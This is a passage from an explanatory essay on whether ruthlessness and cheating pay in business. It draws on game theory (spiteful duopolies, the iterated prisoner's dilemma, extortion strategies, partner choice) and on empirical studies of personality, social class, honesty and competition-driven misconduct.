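*Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) defines an agent's attitude by the weight it puts on other people's payoffs, which is positive for altruism, zero for complete selfishness and negative for spite. To compare these outcomes, the table applies weights of 1, 0 and −1 to the two firms. The last column shows how much customers gain, which is the most they would have paid for the goods minus what they do pay.

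| Weight on the rival's profit | Units made by each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (altruism) | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 0 (selfishness) | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| −1 (spite) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 72 |

The two firms that care about each other behave like a cartel and charge the highest price, while the spiteful firms give their customers the best deal. Selection can therefore favour harming rivals, and everyone who buys from the spiteful firms can still benefit. But this lasts only as long as both firms stay in business. If one fails, the survivor can make 6 units, charge 6 and earn 36, and the customers' gain falls back to 18.

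Firms can reach the same result without anyone going out of business. Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly*, considered two firms that compete for a fixed prize or bonus, each playing a strategy the other cannot beat. Profits again fall to zero, and if the firms go back to maximising profit, output drops substantially. A company that pays its managers for beating a competitor might therefore give them an incentive to behave spitefully.

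Imitation can have this effect too. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) models firms that copy whichever of them earned the most in the last period and occasionally try another output at random. Suppose two firms are each making 4 units and one tries 6. It earns 12, which is less than before but more than its rival's 8, so the rival copies it, and both then make 6 and earn nothing. If one then tries 5, it earns less than the other and goes back to 6. In the long run, the firms spend nearly all their time at the output where price equals cost, which economists call Walrasian after Léon Walras.

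Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) found in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that the slightest difference in costs between firms undermines the theory. A firm with lower costs can still earn the most after making a slightly worse choice, and the others will copy that choice, so the whole industry can drift to any common level of output. When they tested this in experiments, however, the Walrasian outcome still predicted people's behaviour well. In other experiments, by Daniel Friedman, Huck and colleagues, people were drawn to imitation at first but learned to stop. People may therefore be more likely to copy the most profitable rival in an unfamiliar market than in one they know well.

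Customers benefit from the duopoly only because the firms compete by selling more. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended Vega-Redondo's result to games where people draw on a shared resource or spend money competing for a prize. To reuse the earlier figures, suppose two crews fish the same lake, and the catch per day's fishing is 12 minus the total number of days they fish. At 4 days each, they catch 16 apiece. If each tries to outdo the other, they fish 6 days each and catch nothing, and nobody gets cheaper fish. Two companies that lobby for the same licence could likewise spend everything it is worth.

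### What the models leave out

Nobody in these models can lie, steal or break a promise. Cole and Dunn always pay their debts, and a firm that wants to hurt its rival can do so only by selling more. The models therefore show how selection works when the law already rules out force and fraud, but not whether either would be profitable if it were possible.

The duopoly model also leaves out reputation. Customers pay the market price and do not care which firm they buy from, so how a firm treats people does not affect its sales. Models of repeated games, in which the same players meet again and remember what happened, are designed to include reputation.

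The models also keep the traders' patience and the firms' aims fixed. A real fortune passes to heirs, who may be less patient or more generous than the person who made it. The giver's share fell so far because his fortune grew at 4% a year while the other man's grew at 5%, for 1,000 years. If cheating added a percentage point to an investor's annual return for that long, it would put him just as far ahead of an honest rival. Whether the advantage lasted would depend mainly on how the people he cheated responded.

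## When does niceness outcompete ruthlessness?

People who find out that a trader has cheated them can cheat him in return, stop dealing with him or warn others. Game theorists study retaliation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or cheat without knowing the other's choice. Suppose a miller and a baker swap sealed sacks of flour for sealed envelopes of cash. The miller can mix chalk into the flour, and the baker can leave out some of the money. If both are honest, each gains 3. If both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, he gains 5 and the other gains nothing. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If they trade only once and care only about their own gains, both will cheat, and each will gain 1 instead of 3.

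### Dealing with the same people again

Now suppose they trade every week, and each stays honest until the other cheats, then cheats for ever. An honest miller gains 3 a week. If he cheats, he gains 5 this week and 1 in every later week, so cheating earns him an extra 2 now and costs him 2 a week from then on. Let δ be the value he puts on a gain next week compared with the same gain today. All the later weeks together then count for δ/(1 − δ) times as much as this one, and honesty pays if

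2 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2

which means that δ must be at least 0.5. For other payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the gain from cheating an honest partner, R is the gain when both are honest and P is the gain when both cheat.

The miller's δ depends on how patient he is and how likely he is to trade with the baker again. If he is perfectly patient, but the baker has a 60% chance of moving away each week, δ is 0.4 and the miller will cheat. A fixed closing date is even worse for trust. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* points out that mutual cheating is the only equilibrium if the players know how many rounds they will play. Nobody can retaliate after the last week, so both cheat in it. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating the week before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first week.

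When retaliation is milder, δ must be higher to keep players honest. A player using tit for tat cooperates at first, then copies his partner's last move. Against a baker who does this, the miller can cheat one week and make amends the next, earning 5 and 0 in alternate weeks. Honesty pays at least as well only if δ is two thirds or more.

Retaliation also does little for a lone honest trader among cheats, because he loses the first round with everyone he meets. He needs a few partners like himself. If δ is 0.9, tit-for-tat players do better than the cheats around them once about 5% of their dealings are with each other.

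The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested strategies for the repeated game in two computer tournaments, and tit for tat won both. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists four properties he found in successful strategies: their users never cheat first, they retaliate, they forgive a partner who reforms, and they are easy to understand. Axelrod called never cheating first "niceness", but a completely selfish player could follow the same rule because it benefits him. A tit-for-tat player can never outscore his partner in a match, but he won the tournaments because both players tended to score well in his matches.

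Tit for tat copes badly with mistakes. If one sack goes astray and the baker takes this for cheating, he retaliates, the miller retaliates a week later, and they keep taking turns, averaging 2.5 each instead of 3. After another mistake they may both cheat every week. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind. Axelrod's winner therefore won partly because of which other strategies were entered.

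### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies that seemed to favour ruthlessness even in a game that goes on for ever. One player can force a fixed relationship between the two scores, whatever the other does. Suppose the miller wants his score to exceed 1, the payoff from mutual cheating, by three times as much as the baker's does. He can arrange this by being honest with a probability that depends on what both did the previous week: 11/13 if both were honest, 1/2 if only the baker cheated, 7/26 if only the miller cheated, and 0 if both cheated.

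A baker who is always honest then averages 1.91 a week, and the miller averages 3.73. If the baker cheats in return, both incomes fall towards 1. As long as the miller won't change his strategy, the baker can raise his own income only by raising the miller's by three times as much.

This extortion works on a partner who adjusts to the miller without ever trying to make the miller adjust to him. Two extortioners who meet end up cheating each other every week and gaining 1 each. As extortion spreads through a population, extortioners meet each other more often and their incomes fall.

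*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) studies populations in which players tend to copy others who earn more. It identifies a group of "generous" strategies, which fix the relationship between the two players' scores so that either both get the full gain from cooperation or the generous player falls further short of it than the partner does. A generous player therefore never outscores its partner, yet generous strategies came to dominate all but the smallest populations. When populations could explore every strategy that depends only on the previous round, they spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than expected by chance.

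There is a limit to how generous a successful player can be. Let χ be the partner's shortfall divided by the generous player's. In a population of N players, selection cannot favour any replacement for a generous strategy of this kind if χ is less than 1 and at least

(N + 1)/(2N − 1)

In a large population, the minimum χ is just over one half. If a cheat ends up 1 short of the gain from full cooperation, a generous player can therefore end up almost 2 short and still succeed. With three players, the minimum is 0.8, so he can end up only 1.25 short. With two players, it is 1, which rules out generosity. When there is only one rival, falling behind him is the same as losing, which is also why spite can be advantageous in a duopoly. In a large population, a generous player can lose to every cheat and still come out ahead, because he earns so much from others like himself.

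Tournament results fit this pattern. According to *Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* (2023), Stewart and Plotkin reran Axelrod's contest with the new strategies included. Extortionate players won the most individual matches, but a cooperative strategy earned a higher total than tit for tat. A manager who judges buyers by how often they outbargain suppliers may therefore promote the wrong ones.

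Extortion can still succeed when the two sides belong to separate populations, because extortioners then don't have to deal with each other as they become more common. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that it benefits whichever population evolves more slowly. They suggested that this might affect how host species evolve alongside the organisms that live inside them. A supermarket that revises its terms once a decade might similarly gain by squeezing suppliers who adjust every season.

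They can also avoid it by recognising each other. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze, whose work *The Art of War* summarises, found that strategies like Press and Dyson's are generally unstable but can succeed if players can identify their opponents and treat their own kind differently. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) compared 164 strategies and found that the best at resisting newcomers used a kind of handshake, an opening sequence of moves by which players recognise their own type. Members of such a group can be honest with each other and still be ruthless towards everyone else.

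### The freedom to leave

Most traders can also respond to a cheat by going elsewhere. In the 1990s the biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein used the term "biological markets" for exchanges in which animals choose among partners, so that the terms of trade depend on supply and demand. Cleaner wrasse are small fish that eat parasites off larger fish, known as clients. They prefer to eat the mucus that protects the clients' skin, which is a form of cheating. Clients that roam widely can visit another cleaner after a bad experience, and cleaners tend to serve them ahead of clients that have only one cleaner within reach.

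Freedom to leave can also help cheats. If bakers leave a miller after one bad sack, but he finds a new baker every week, he gains 5 a week by cheating, while an honest miller gains 3. If he loses a week finding each new baker, his average falls to 2.5, and he does better by being honest, provided he is patient. Partner choice discourages cheating when cheats have trouble replacing the partners they lose, either because new partners are scarce or because potential partners have heard about the cheating.

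A good reputation is valuable because a seller who cheats one customer can lose the others too. If a miller cheats a baker, the baker alone can take away only his own business. But if he tells the other bakers, a single bad sack of flour may cost the miller all his future sales. That threat can deter cheating even when each customer buys only once. A hotel whose guests never return can still lose a great deal from one guest's review. But the information has to be accurate. If hotels can buy good reviews or slander their rivals, the money goes to whoever is best at managing appearances.

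### Paying to find honest partners

Retaliation and reputation are useless against cheating that nobody can detect. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* recounts an example of this from the economist Robert Frank, in which two friends consider opening a restaurant. One would cook and the other would keep the books. The cook could exaggerate what he spends on food, and the bookkeeper could falsify the accounts. If each expects the other to cheat whenever it is safe, they won't open the restaurant.

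Two people who would feel too guilty to cheat could open the restaurant and both make money, but only if each can tell that the other would feel this guilt. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that emotions can provide the evidence. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but people who need someone they can trust will prefer a known blusher. In this argument, people benefit from the disposition itself and not just from honest behaviour, because a selfish person who is honest only when someone is watching would not be a safe partner.

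Telling honest people from cheats usually takes some effort, and this determines how many honest people there can be. Suppose two honest partners gain 4 each and two cheats gain 2 each, while a cheat gains 6 from an honest partner, who gets nothing. An honest person can give up 1 to find out who else is honest and deal only with them, for a net gain of 3. If he doesn't, he takes whoever comes along and gains 4h on average, where h is the share of the population that is honest. He will therefore check if 4h is less than 3, which means fewer than 75% of people are honest.

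When fewer than 75% of people are honest, honest people check their partners and gain 3. Cheats can partner only with each other and gain 2, so honesty spreads. Above 75%, nobody checks. If h is the share of people who are honest, a cheat then gains 6h + 2(1 − h), or 2 + 4h, which is always 2 more than an honest person gains, so cheating spreads. The population settles at about three honest people for every cheat. Cheats survive because honest people are common enough that checking seems a waste of money.

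With these payoffs, the stable share of honest people is 1 − c/4, where c is the cost of checking. If c rises from 1 to 1.6, the share falls from 75% to 60%. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Living Economics' teaching summary of Frank's argument, also concludes that costlier detection leads to more cheats. If c rises above 2, the share of honest people drops to zero, because an honest person who checks ends up with less than the 2 that cheats get from each other.

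The model assumes that anyone who makes the effort to check whether someone is honest gets the right answer. In practice, a cheat who learns to look honest gains more than anyone, and the better he gets at it, the harder honest people must work to detect him. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes this as an arms race that may end in a standoff but could also be won by either side. Frank thought that people would scrutinise each other more as cheats did more harm. But cheats also have a reason to get better at deception, and nothing in the model guarantees that they will fall behind.

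### When other people can see what you want

Five years after Frank's article, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered the indirect evolutionary approach. It assumes that people act on their preferences, which may be generous, selfish or vengeful, but that these preferences spread according to the material gains they bring. Even if he never thinks about success, a person who would hate to cheat may therefore have more successors than one who cares only about money.

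Suppose an investor is deciding whether to let a manager run a restaurant unsupervised. An honest manager would earn each of them 3. A dishonest one would take 5 and leave the investor with a loss of 1. If investors can see which managers are honest, they hire only those, and the dishonest ones earn nothing. If investors cannot tell, they will hire anyone as long as at least a quarter of managers are honest. Dishonest managers then earn 5 to the honest managers' 3, and their share grows until investors stop hiring. If investors can spot more than 40% of dishonest managers, honest managers earn more on average.

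When others can observe a firm's motives, a taste for harm can be profitable too. In the duopoly, a firm that spitefully makes 6 units earns 12 instead of 16 if its rival still makes 4. But if the rival knows about the spite beforehand, it cuts back to 3 units to protect the price, and the spiteful firm earns 18. Customers and business partners reward visible honesty because they want to deal with honest people, but a competitor may give way to someone it fears.

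If people can't see each other's preferences and meet at random, selfishness tends to win. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found this in 2007, as Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo had earlier. An unselfish person gives something up to help others but gets nothing in return, because nobody can recognise that he is unselfish.

Dekel and his co-authors also found that a little information can upset this outcome. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) describes their result that even stable patterns of behaviour may break down if people occasionally see a signal that fully reveals someone's preferences. For example, a few people might cheat everyone except those the signal identifies as their own kind, and gain by cooperating with them. Pardo showed that the result depends on the quality of the signal. If each signal reveals almost nothing, the old patterns survive however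 often people see it. A rare but reliable test of character could therefore matter more than frequent vague impressions.

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, showed that unselfish preferences can survive even when nobody can see them. They dropped the assumption that people meet at random. If people inherit their values from parents, teachers or neighbours, and mostly deal with others from the same background, they tend to meet people who share their values without needing to recognise them. The index of assortativity measures this tendency, from 0 if people meet at random to 1 if they meet only those who share their values.

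In their model, the preferences that selection favours take the form

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the material gain from doing x when the other person does y. The second term, π(x, x), is what a person would gain if the other did the same, so it represents the moral question "what if everybody did that?" The weight κ is the degree of morality, from 0 for a purely selfish person to 1 for one who considers only the moral question. Alger and Weibull show that selection favours a κ equal to the index of assortativity. When assortativity is high, people mostly meet others like themselves, so cheats soon meet other cheats and lose what they gained from everyone else.

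If the miller and baker meet only once, they always cheat when both have κ below 0.25 and are always honest when both have κ above two thirds. When both have κ of 0.5, each is honest two thirds of the time. So a little morality may not change behaviour in this game, although in others, such as sharing the cost of a public good, any increase in κ raises what people contribute.

The model takes the index of assortativity as given. The index may be high in a village where families have traded with each other for generations, but it is probably low for a national retailer that buys from thousands of strangers. To raise it by choosing honest suppliers, the retailer has to be able to recognise them, which brings back the problem of observability.

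### Where ruthlessness pays

A trader who sells once to each customer, and whose customers never talk to each other, has nothing to fear from retaliation or gossip. Quick turnover can put regular traders in nearly the same position. In the simulations in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010), whether cooperation or cheating evolved depended partly on how fast new players replaced old ones, and also on mutation and memory.

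Cheating that is hard to detect has much the same effect as a short relationship. If the baker notices chalk in the flour with probability d, the miller will be honest only if δ is at least 1/(1 + d). When the baker always notices, the threshold is the familiar 0.5. When he notices one time in ten, it rises to 0.91, so a partnership that would easily survive if cheating were always noticed may fail if the goods are hard to inspect. The calculation is the same whether the miller is a person, a company or a computer program.

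Customers and suppliers who cannot leave are also easy to exploit, even in a long relationship where everyone can see what is happening. Suppose it would cost one of Birch's suppliers £50,000 to replace Birch as a customer. Birch can pay late, demand discounts and send back good stock, and the supplier will stay as long as this costs it less than £50,000 in total. A supplier with a dozen other buyers would leave much sooner. Birch may therefore treat the two suppliers quite differently even if its attitude to both is the same, and a survey of only the suppliers with alternatives would make it look like a decent company.

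Some victims have no way to retaliate. If a tannery poisons a river, the village downstream can't take its business elsewhere, because it buys nothing from the tannery. The tannery's customers get cheaper leather and may have no reason to punish it. It can treat them honestly, build an excellent reputation and outgrow a cleaner rival, because the people it harms are not part of the market in which it competes.

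## Do ruthless people do better in business?

Psychologists have compared the pay, rank, wealth and work results of harsh and gentle people. Very few of these studies measure ruthlessness itself. Many use questionnaires about agreeableness, one of the "big five" personality traits. People who score low on it tend to be quarrelsome, cold and selfish. A buyer at Birch who charms everyone in the office but withholds payment from his suppliers might score as agreeable, while a bad-tempered bookkeeper who has never cheated anyone might not. Findings about disagreeable people may therefore not apply to ruthless ones.

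### Pay

Disagreeable men seem to earn more than agreeable ones. *Do Nice Guys-and Gals-Really Finish Last?* (Judge, Livingston and Hurst, 2012) found across four studies that agreeable people had lower incomes, and that agreeableness cost men more than women. According to the newspaper Metro, three of the studies drew on surveys of 10,000 workers over about 20 years, and the less agreeable men earned 18% more than the agreeable ones, or $9,972 a year. The Mendoza School of Business, at Judge's university, reports a gap of $19,241 between men with very low and very high agreeableness scores in a sample of 1,692 people, after allowing for the kinds of jobs they did. This gap may be so much larger because it compares the two extremes.

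These gaps are big, but they need not come from ruthlessness. A study of promotions, *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes*, notes that agreeable employees are typically undemanding and may even sacrifice their careers to please others. A man who never asks for a rise will probably earn less than one who asks every year, even if neither would cheat anyone. Judge's fourth study, an experiment, pointed to a backlash against agreeable men. If employers penalise men for being gentle, disagreeable men will earn more even if their harshness makes no money for anybody.

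Agreeable people did better in other ways. The Psychologist reports that they were more satisfied with their lives, less stressed and more involved in their communities, and that they had stronger social networks.

### Power

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage*, looked at power separately from pay, since a well-paid lawyer can have little say in how her firm is run. They also avoided the common flaw of measuring personality after careers have begun. Students at three American universities had filled in a personality questionnaire between 1999 and 2008. In 2018, an average of 14 years later, 457 of them reported how much influence they had at work, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they ranked.

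Disagreeableness made almost no difference to how much power people had. Each extra standard deviation of disagreeableness was associated with 0.045 of a standard deviation more power, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The same increase in extraversion would move them to about the 60th. The margin of error for disagreeableness runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so a small advantage is still possible.

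Anderson and colleagues then repeated the study with 214 other alumni and asked 540 of their co-workers to rate them. Disagreeableness again had almost no effect on power (0.02), apparently because two tendencies offset each other. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which was associated with less. The researchers estimated that the aggression added 0.11 of a standard deviation to a disagreeable person's power and the lack of generosity took away 0.16. Disagreeable people did no better in organisations with a harsh, selfish culture.

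The result does not rule out an advantage for ruthless people. Aggression and generosity were both associated with power, so someone who bullied or helped people depending on which worked might benefit from both. That describes a ruthless person better than a habitual bully, and a questionnaire about agreeableness would probably fail to identify such a person. Anderson and colleagues also point out that organisations promoted nasty people as often as anyone else, rather than keeping them out of power.

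The participants in both studies were mostly graduates of selective universities. Only about a third of those contacted for the first study replied, although their personalities were similar to those of non-respondents. That study also excluded the self-employed and anyone in an organisation with fewer than five employees, so it provides evidence about who rises within a firm but very little about who succeeds in starting one. In the second study, participants chose which co-workers would rate them.

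### Becoming a leader and being a good one

A trait that helps someone get a senior job may make them worse at it. In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) looked for this pattern in research on psychopathic tendencies, a combination of boldness, impulsiveness and lack of empathy that rarely involves violence in business. The analysis covered 92 studies and found small effects, according to Credé's university, Iowa State (2018). People with these tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but Credé said there was no evidence that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

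In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms wrote that such leaders were also slightly less effective and that their employees strongly disliked them. This resembles Lewontin's mould, in which a variant particle spreads inside the cell but weakens the organism. But with effects this small, a company would have to promote a great many people before anyone noticed the damage.

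People with psychopathic tendencies may be promoted for their boldness rather than their callousness. Landay and Harms found signs that a moderate level of these tendencies might be best for a leader, and they suggest that bold people can make hard decisions when others are too afraid. A single score for psychopathy cannot show whether a company chose someone for his nerve or his lack of sympathy. Men with these tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while women with them were less likely to be seen as effective, so some of the apparent reward for ruthlessness may be for behaving as people expect men to.

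Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, is closer to ruthlessness than either disagreeableness or psychopathy. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples with a total of 43,907 people and found that those who scored higher on Machiavellianism or psychopathy did their jobs less well. But people who are good at deceiving others may also lie on the questionnaire, which is hard to prevent. The high scorers would then include too many clumsy manipulators and too few skilled ones.

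In *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors*, Ten Brinke, Kish and Keltner (2017) judged the traits of 101 managers from their nonverbal behaviour in videos of interviews, rather than from a questionnaire. They then compared these traits with ten years of financial results. Fortune (2017) reported an average return of 7.27%, and 0.88% less for the most psychopathic managers. If these are annual rates and the gap is in percentage points, $100 would have grown over ten years to about $202 with an average manager and $186 with one of the most psychopathic.

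Body language is an uncertain guide to character, and 101 people is a small sample. A bigger problem is that the study measured clients' returns. Hedge funds earn their money from fees, so a manager who persuades clients to leave their money with him can grow richer than a better investor who is less persuasive. The study is good evidence that clients should avoid such managers, but it doesn't show that the managers themselves did badly.

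### Are richer people less ethical?

If ruthlessness were a common route to wealth, we might expect rich people to behave worse than others on average. *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) reported seven studies in which they did. In two of them, observers at Californian junctions recorded which drivers broke the rules, and judged each driver's class by the car's make, age and appearance. Drivers of higher-status cars were more likely to cut in front of other vehicles and to drive on when a pedestrian was waiting to cross. In the laboratory, people led to think of themselves as high in rank took an average of 1.17 sweets from a jar meant for children, while those led to think of themselves as low in rank took 0.60.

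The samples were small, and several of the results were only just statistically significant. The second driving study included only five cars of the lowest status. Discover magazine reported that the psychologist Gregory Francis thought the findings were too good to be true. Small studies often miss a real effect by chance. One of the seven studies had 108 participants, which gave it about a 55% chance of detecting an effect of medium size. If the same was true of the other six, the chance that all seven would detect one was about 1.5%. All seven did report an effect, which suggests that some failures went unreported.

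Later researchers mostly failed to find the effect. Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Social status and unethical behavior*, repeated both driving studies with samples large enough to detect it, and found no sign that people of higher status behaved worse. Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025), in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, repeated a study in which participants imagine hiring someone who wants long-term work for a job they know will soon disappear. Piff and colleagues had found that people of higher class were less likely to tell the candidate the truth. The new study recruited 33,536 people, and those of higher class were slightly less likely to deceive the candidate in the United States and France (a correlation of −0.03 in each) and in India (−0.12), with no clear difference in Switzerland.

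Batruch and colleagues did confirm that, outside Switzerland, people of higher class scored higher on narcissism and felt entitled to more than others. But they were apparently no more willing to lie, at least in an imaginary negotiation.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, studied how people behaved when they did not know they were being watched. Someone in a postal uniform delivered misaddressed letters to 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city, with average wealth of about €2.5 million and €27,000 respectively. Each envelope was thin enough to show a card from a grandfather to his grandson Joost, along with €5 or €20, either in cash or as a bank transfer that only Joost could claim. Rich households sent on 81% of the letters and poor households 38%. Poor people need cash more, but the gap was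 still wide for the bank transfers, at 86% to 48%. After adjusting for factors such as time since payday and distance to a postbox, Andreoni and colleagues estimated this gap at 31 percentage points.

The study tested one small favour in one city, reposting a letter, which takes about three minutes. A landlord might do that for a stranger and still cheat his tenants. The study also did not distinguish people who made their money in business from those who inherited it. Overall, the evidence gives little reason to think that rich people are generally less ethical, but it leaves open how the richest business owners became rich.

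### Why successful people can mislead us

Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in *Mean People Fail* (Graham, 2014) that very few of the most successful people he knew were mean. He thought that fighting wastes a founder's attention, and that the best employees won't work for an unpleasant boss because they have other offers. He also thought that founders who only want money sell their companies too early, while those who want to improve the world carry on and end up richer. In his view, meanness was probably an advantage for most of history, when people got rich by seizing scarce resources, but it is becoming a handicap as more people succeed by making new things.

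Graham admitted that he knew mainly founders, programmers and professors, and guessed that most successful drug lords are mean. But his sample may mislead even about founders, because investors choose whom to back. Suppose 1,000 mean founders and 1,000 decent ones ask for money, and one in ten of each kind would succeed if funded. If investors back every decent founder but only 100 of the mean ones, they will see 100 decent successes and 10 mean ones. They may conclude that meanness ruins companies, although it had no effect on whether the funded companies succeeded. Founders also have good reason to be pleasant to an investor, even if they are mean to their staff.

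To test his claim, Graham would need to know how often mean and decent founders fail, including those investors rejected. He says that his wife Jessica, who co-founded the firm, has been struck by how consistently bad people fail as founders. That is the right comparison, but he gives no figures.

Newspaper readers may make the opposite mistake, because they hear about the ruthless people who became billionaires and not about those who went bankrupt. Suppose that 1,000 ruthless founders take big gambles, and 20 of them make $100 million each while the rest make nothing. Among 1,000 decent founders, 10 make $100 million each, 500 make $5 million each, and the rest make nothing. The decent founders make more on average, $3.5 million compared with $2 million. But a newspaper that profiles everyone who made $100 million will feature twice as many ruthless founders as decent ones.

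Misconduct by the rich may also be more memorable. *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards* reports an American survey in which 2,110 people each read about a rich or a poor person who had done something wrong. They judged the same behaviour less acceptable, and more harmful to society, when the culprit was rich.

Even an accurate count of ruthless people at the top would not show that ruthlessness got them there, because success may have made them ruthless. Anderson and colleagues suggest that some bullying executives became bullies after they gained power. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* examined a different trait and found that open-minded people were more likely to win promotion, and that promotion also made people more open-minded. However, *Cheating at the Top* found that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more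 consistently than power did.

Money can change behaviour too. In the Dutch experiment, poor households became about 8 percentage points less likely to return a letter with each week after payday, while rich households showed no such trend. If being short of money makes people less helpful, their circumstances explain some of the difference between rich and poor, and that part of the difference isn't evidence of which kind of person gets rich.

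Selection requires a successful trait to become more common. Disagreeable men may earn 18% more than agreeable ones, but higher pay alone doesn't increase their number. They would also have to hire and promote people like themselves, raise children who take after them, or attract imitators. Imitation could spread ruthlessness even if ruthlessness gave no advantage, because people can copy only the winners they hear about. Anderson and colleagues worry about this, and quote a journalist who thought that readers of Steve Jobs's biography might decide to become nastier in the hope of matching his success.

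## Does competition make firms and people behave worse?

Business could become more ruthless even if ruthless people never got ahead, because owners who would rather behave well may not be able to afford to. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) assumed that owners value decent conduct and, as with most things people value, spend more on it when they are richer. He argued that if some firms find a nasty way to cut costs, they can lower their prices, which reduces the incomes of other owners in the trade and so the amount they are willing to spend on being decent.

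Suppose the owner of a shoe factory could make £300,000 a year if she hired children. She hires only adults and makes £240,000, giving up a fifth of what she could earn, and she would accept losing up to a quarter. Then her rivals hire children and cut their prices. Matching those prices would lower her profit by £160,000 a year whether or not she hired children, leaving her with £140,000 if she did and £80,000 if she didn't. Hiring only adults would now mean giving up 43% of what she could earn, so she hires children too, although her values have not changed. If prices fell further, she might have to choose between hiring children and closing, and owners who refuse to hire children could disappear from the trade.

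Whether competition among firms spreads misconduct depends on whether the misconduct saves money, as Shleifer's discussion of bribery shows. An importer who bribes a customs officer to charge him too little duty can undercut honest importers, and neither man has any reason to report the other, so competition spreads this kind of bribe. A shopkeeper who has to bribe an official for a permit he was already entitled to has higher costs and good reason to complain, so competition among firms doesn't spread this kind. But if senior officials auction off government posts, competition among officials can spread both kinds, because honest candidates can't afford the jobs.

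Shleifer still expected competition to improve conduct in the long run by making societies richer. If the factory owner's possible income rose from £140,000 to £420,000 and hiring adults still cost her an extra £60,000, that would be only 14% of her possible income, and she would go back to hiring them. Richer societies can also pay for better law enforcement. Citing the economist Benjamin Friedman, Shleifer added that as people grow richer, their moral views become less tribal.

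The harm and the benefit reach different people at different speeds. Falling prices hurt owners in one trade, perhaps within a year. Economic growth takes decades, and most of the extra income goes to people outside the trade, who may not spend it on shoes made by adults. Shleifer thought that in the short run most shoppers want cheap shoes and do not care who makes them. Growth also helps only if the extra cost of hiring adults rises more slowly than incomes. If it triples as well, to £180,000, the owner again loses 43% by hiring them. Shleifer did not estimate the size of either effect.

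### Garages that pass dirty cars

Some customers want a firm to break the rules. New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests by 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. A mechanic can erase the fault codes from a car's computer just before the test, or secretly test a clean car of the same model instead.

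The test fee is small, but garages can earn much more from a customer's servicing and repairs. These cost over $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, and garages typically keep about half of such bills as gross margin. Drivers whose cars failed the test were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

Bennett and colleagues found that each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, this means that with one more competitor, about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise fail passes instead. The first competitor has roughly three times that effect.

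Areas with many garages might have cleaner cars, so the researchers allowed for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area. They also looked at 442 garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of the police or a university. These garages have no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when there were more garages nearby. This is good evidence that rivalry caused the leniency at other garages, rather than something else about these areas.

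New garages are under the most pressure, since 40% of them stop testing within a year and another 34% in the year after. Each extra neighbour raised a new garage's pass rate about four times as much as an established garage's. Bennett and colleagues conclude that new entrants lead a "race to the bottom". But new garages with no neighbours were almost a percentage point stricter than established ones. On these figures, new garages become more lenient than established ones only when they have five or more neighbours, and the average in the data is 1.6.

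The comparison doesn't show how much of the effect comes from garages becoming more lenient and how much from strict garages closing. The effect seems to come more from firms than from individual inspectors. Earlier research by Pierce and Snyder found that inspectors who change jobs adopt the pass rate of their new garage.

### Hidden profits in China

A firm can also cheat in ways its customers never notice. Cai and Liu (2009), in *Competition and Corporate Tax Avoidance*, found that Chinese industrial firms avoided more tax when they faced more competition. To detect hidden profits, they estimated each firm's profit from national accounting data and compared it with the profit the firm reported. They also used changes in government policy to check that competition was the cause.

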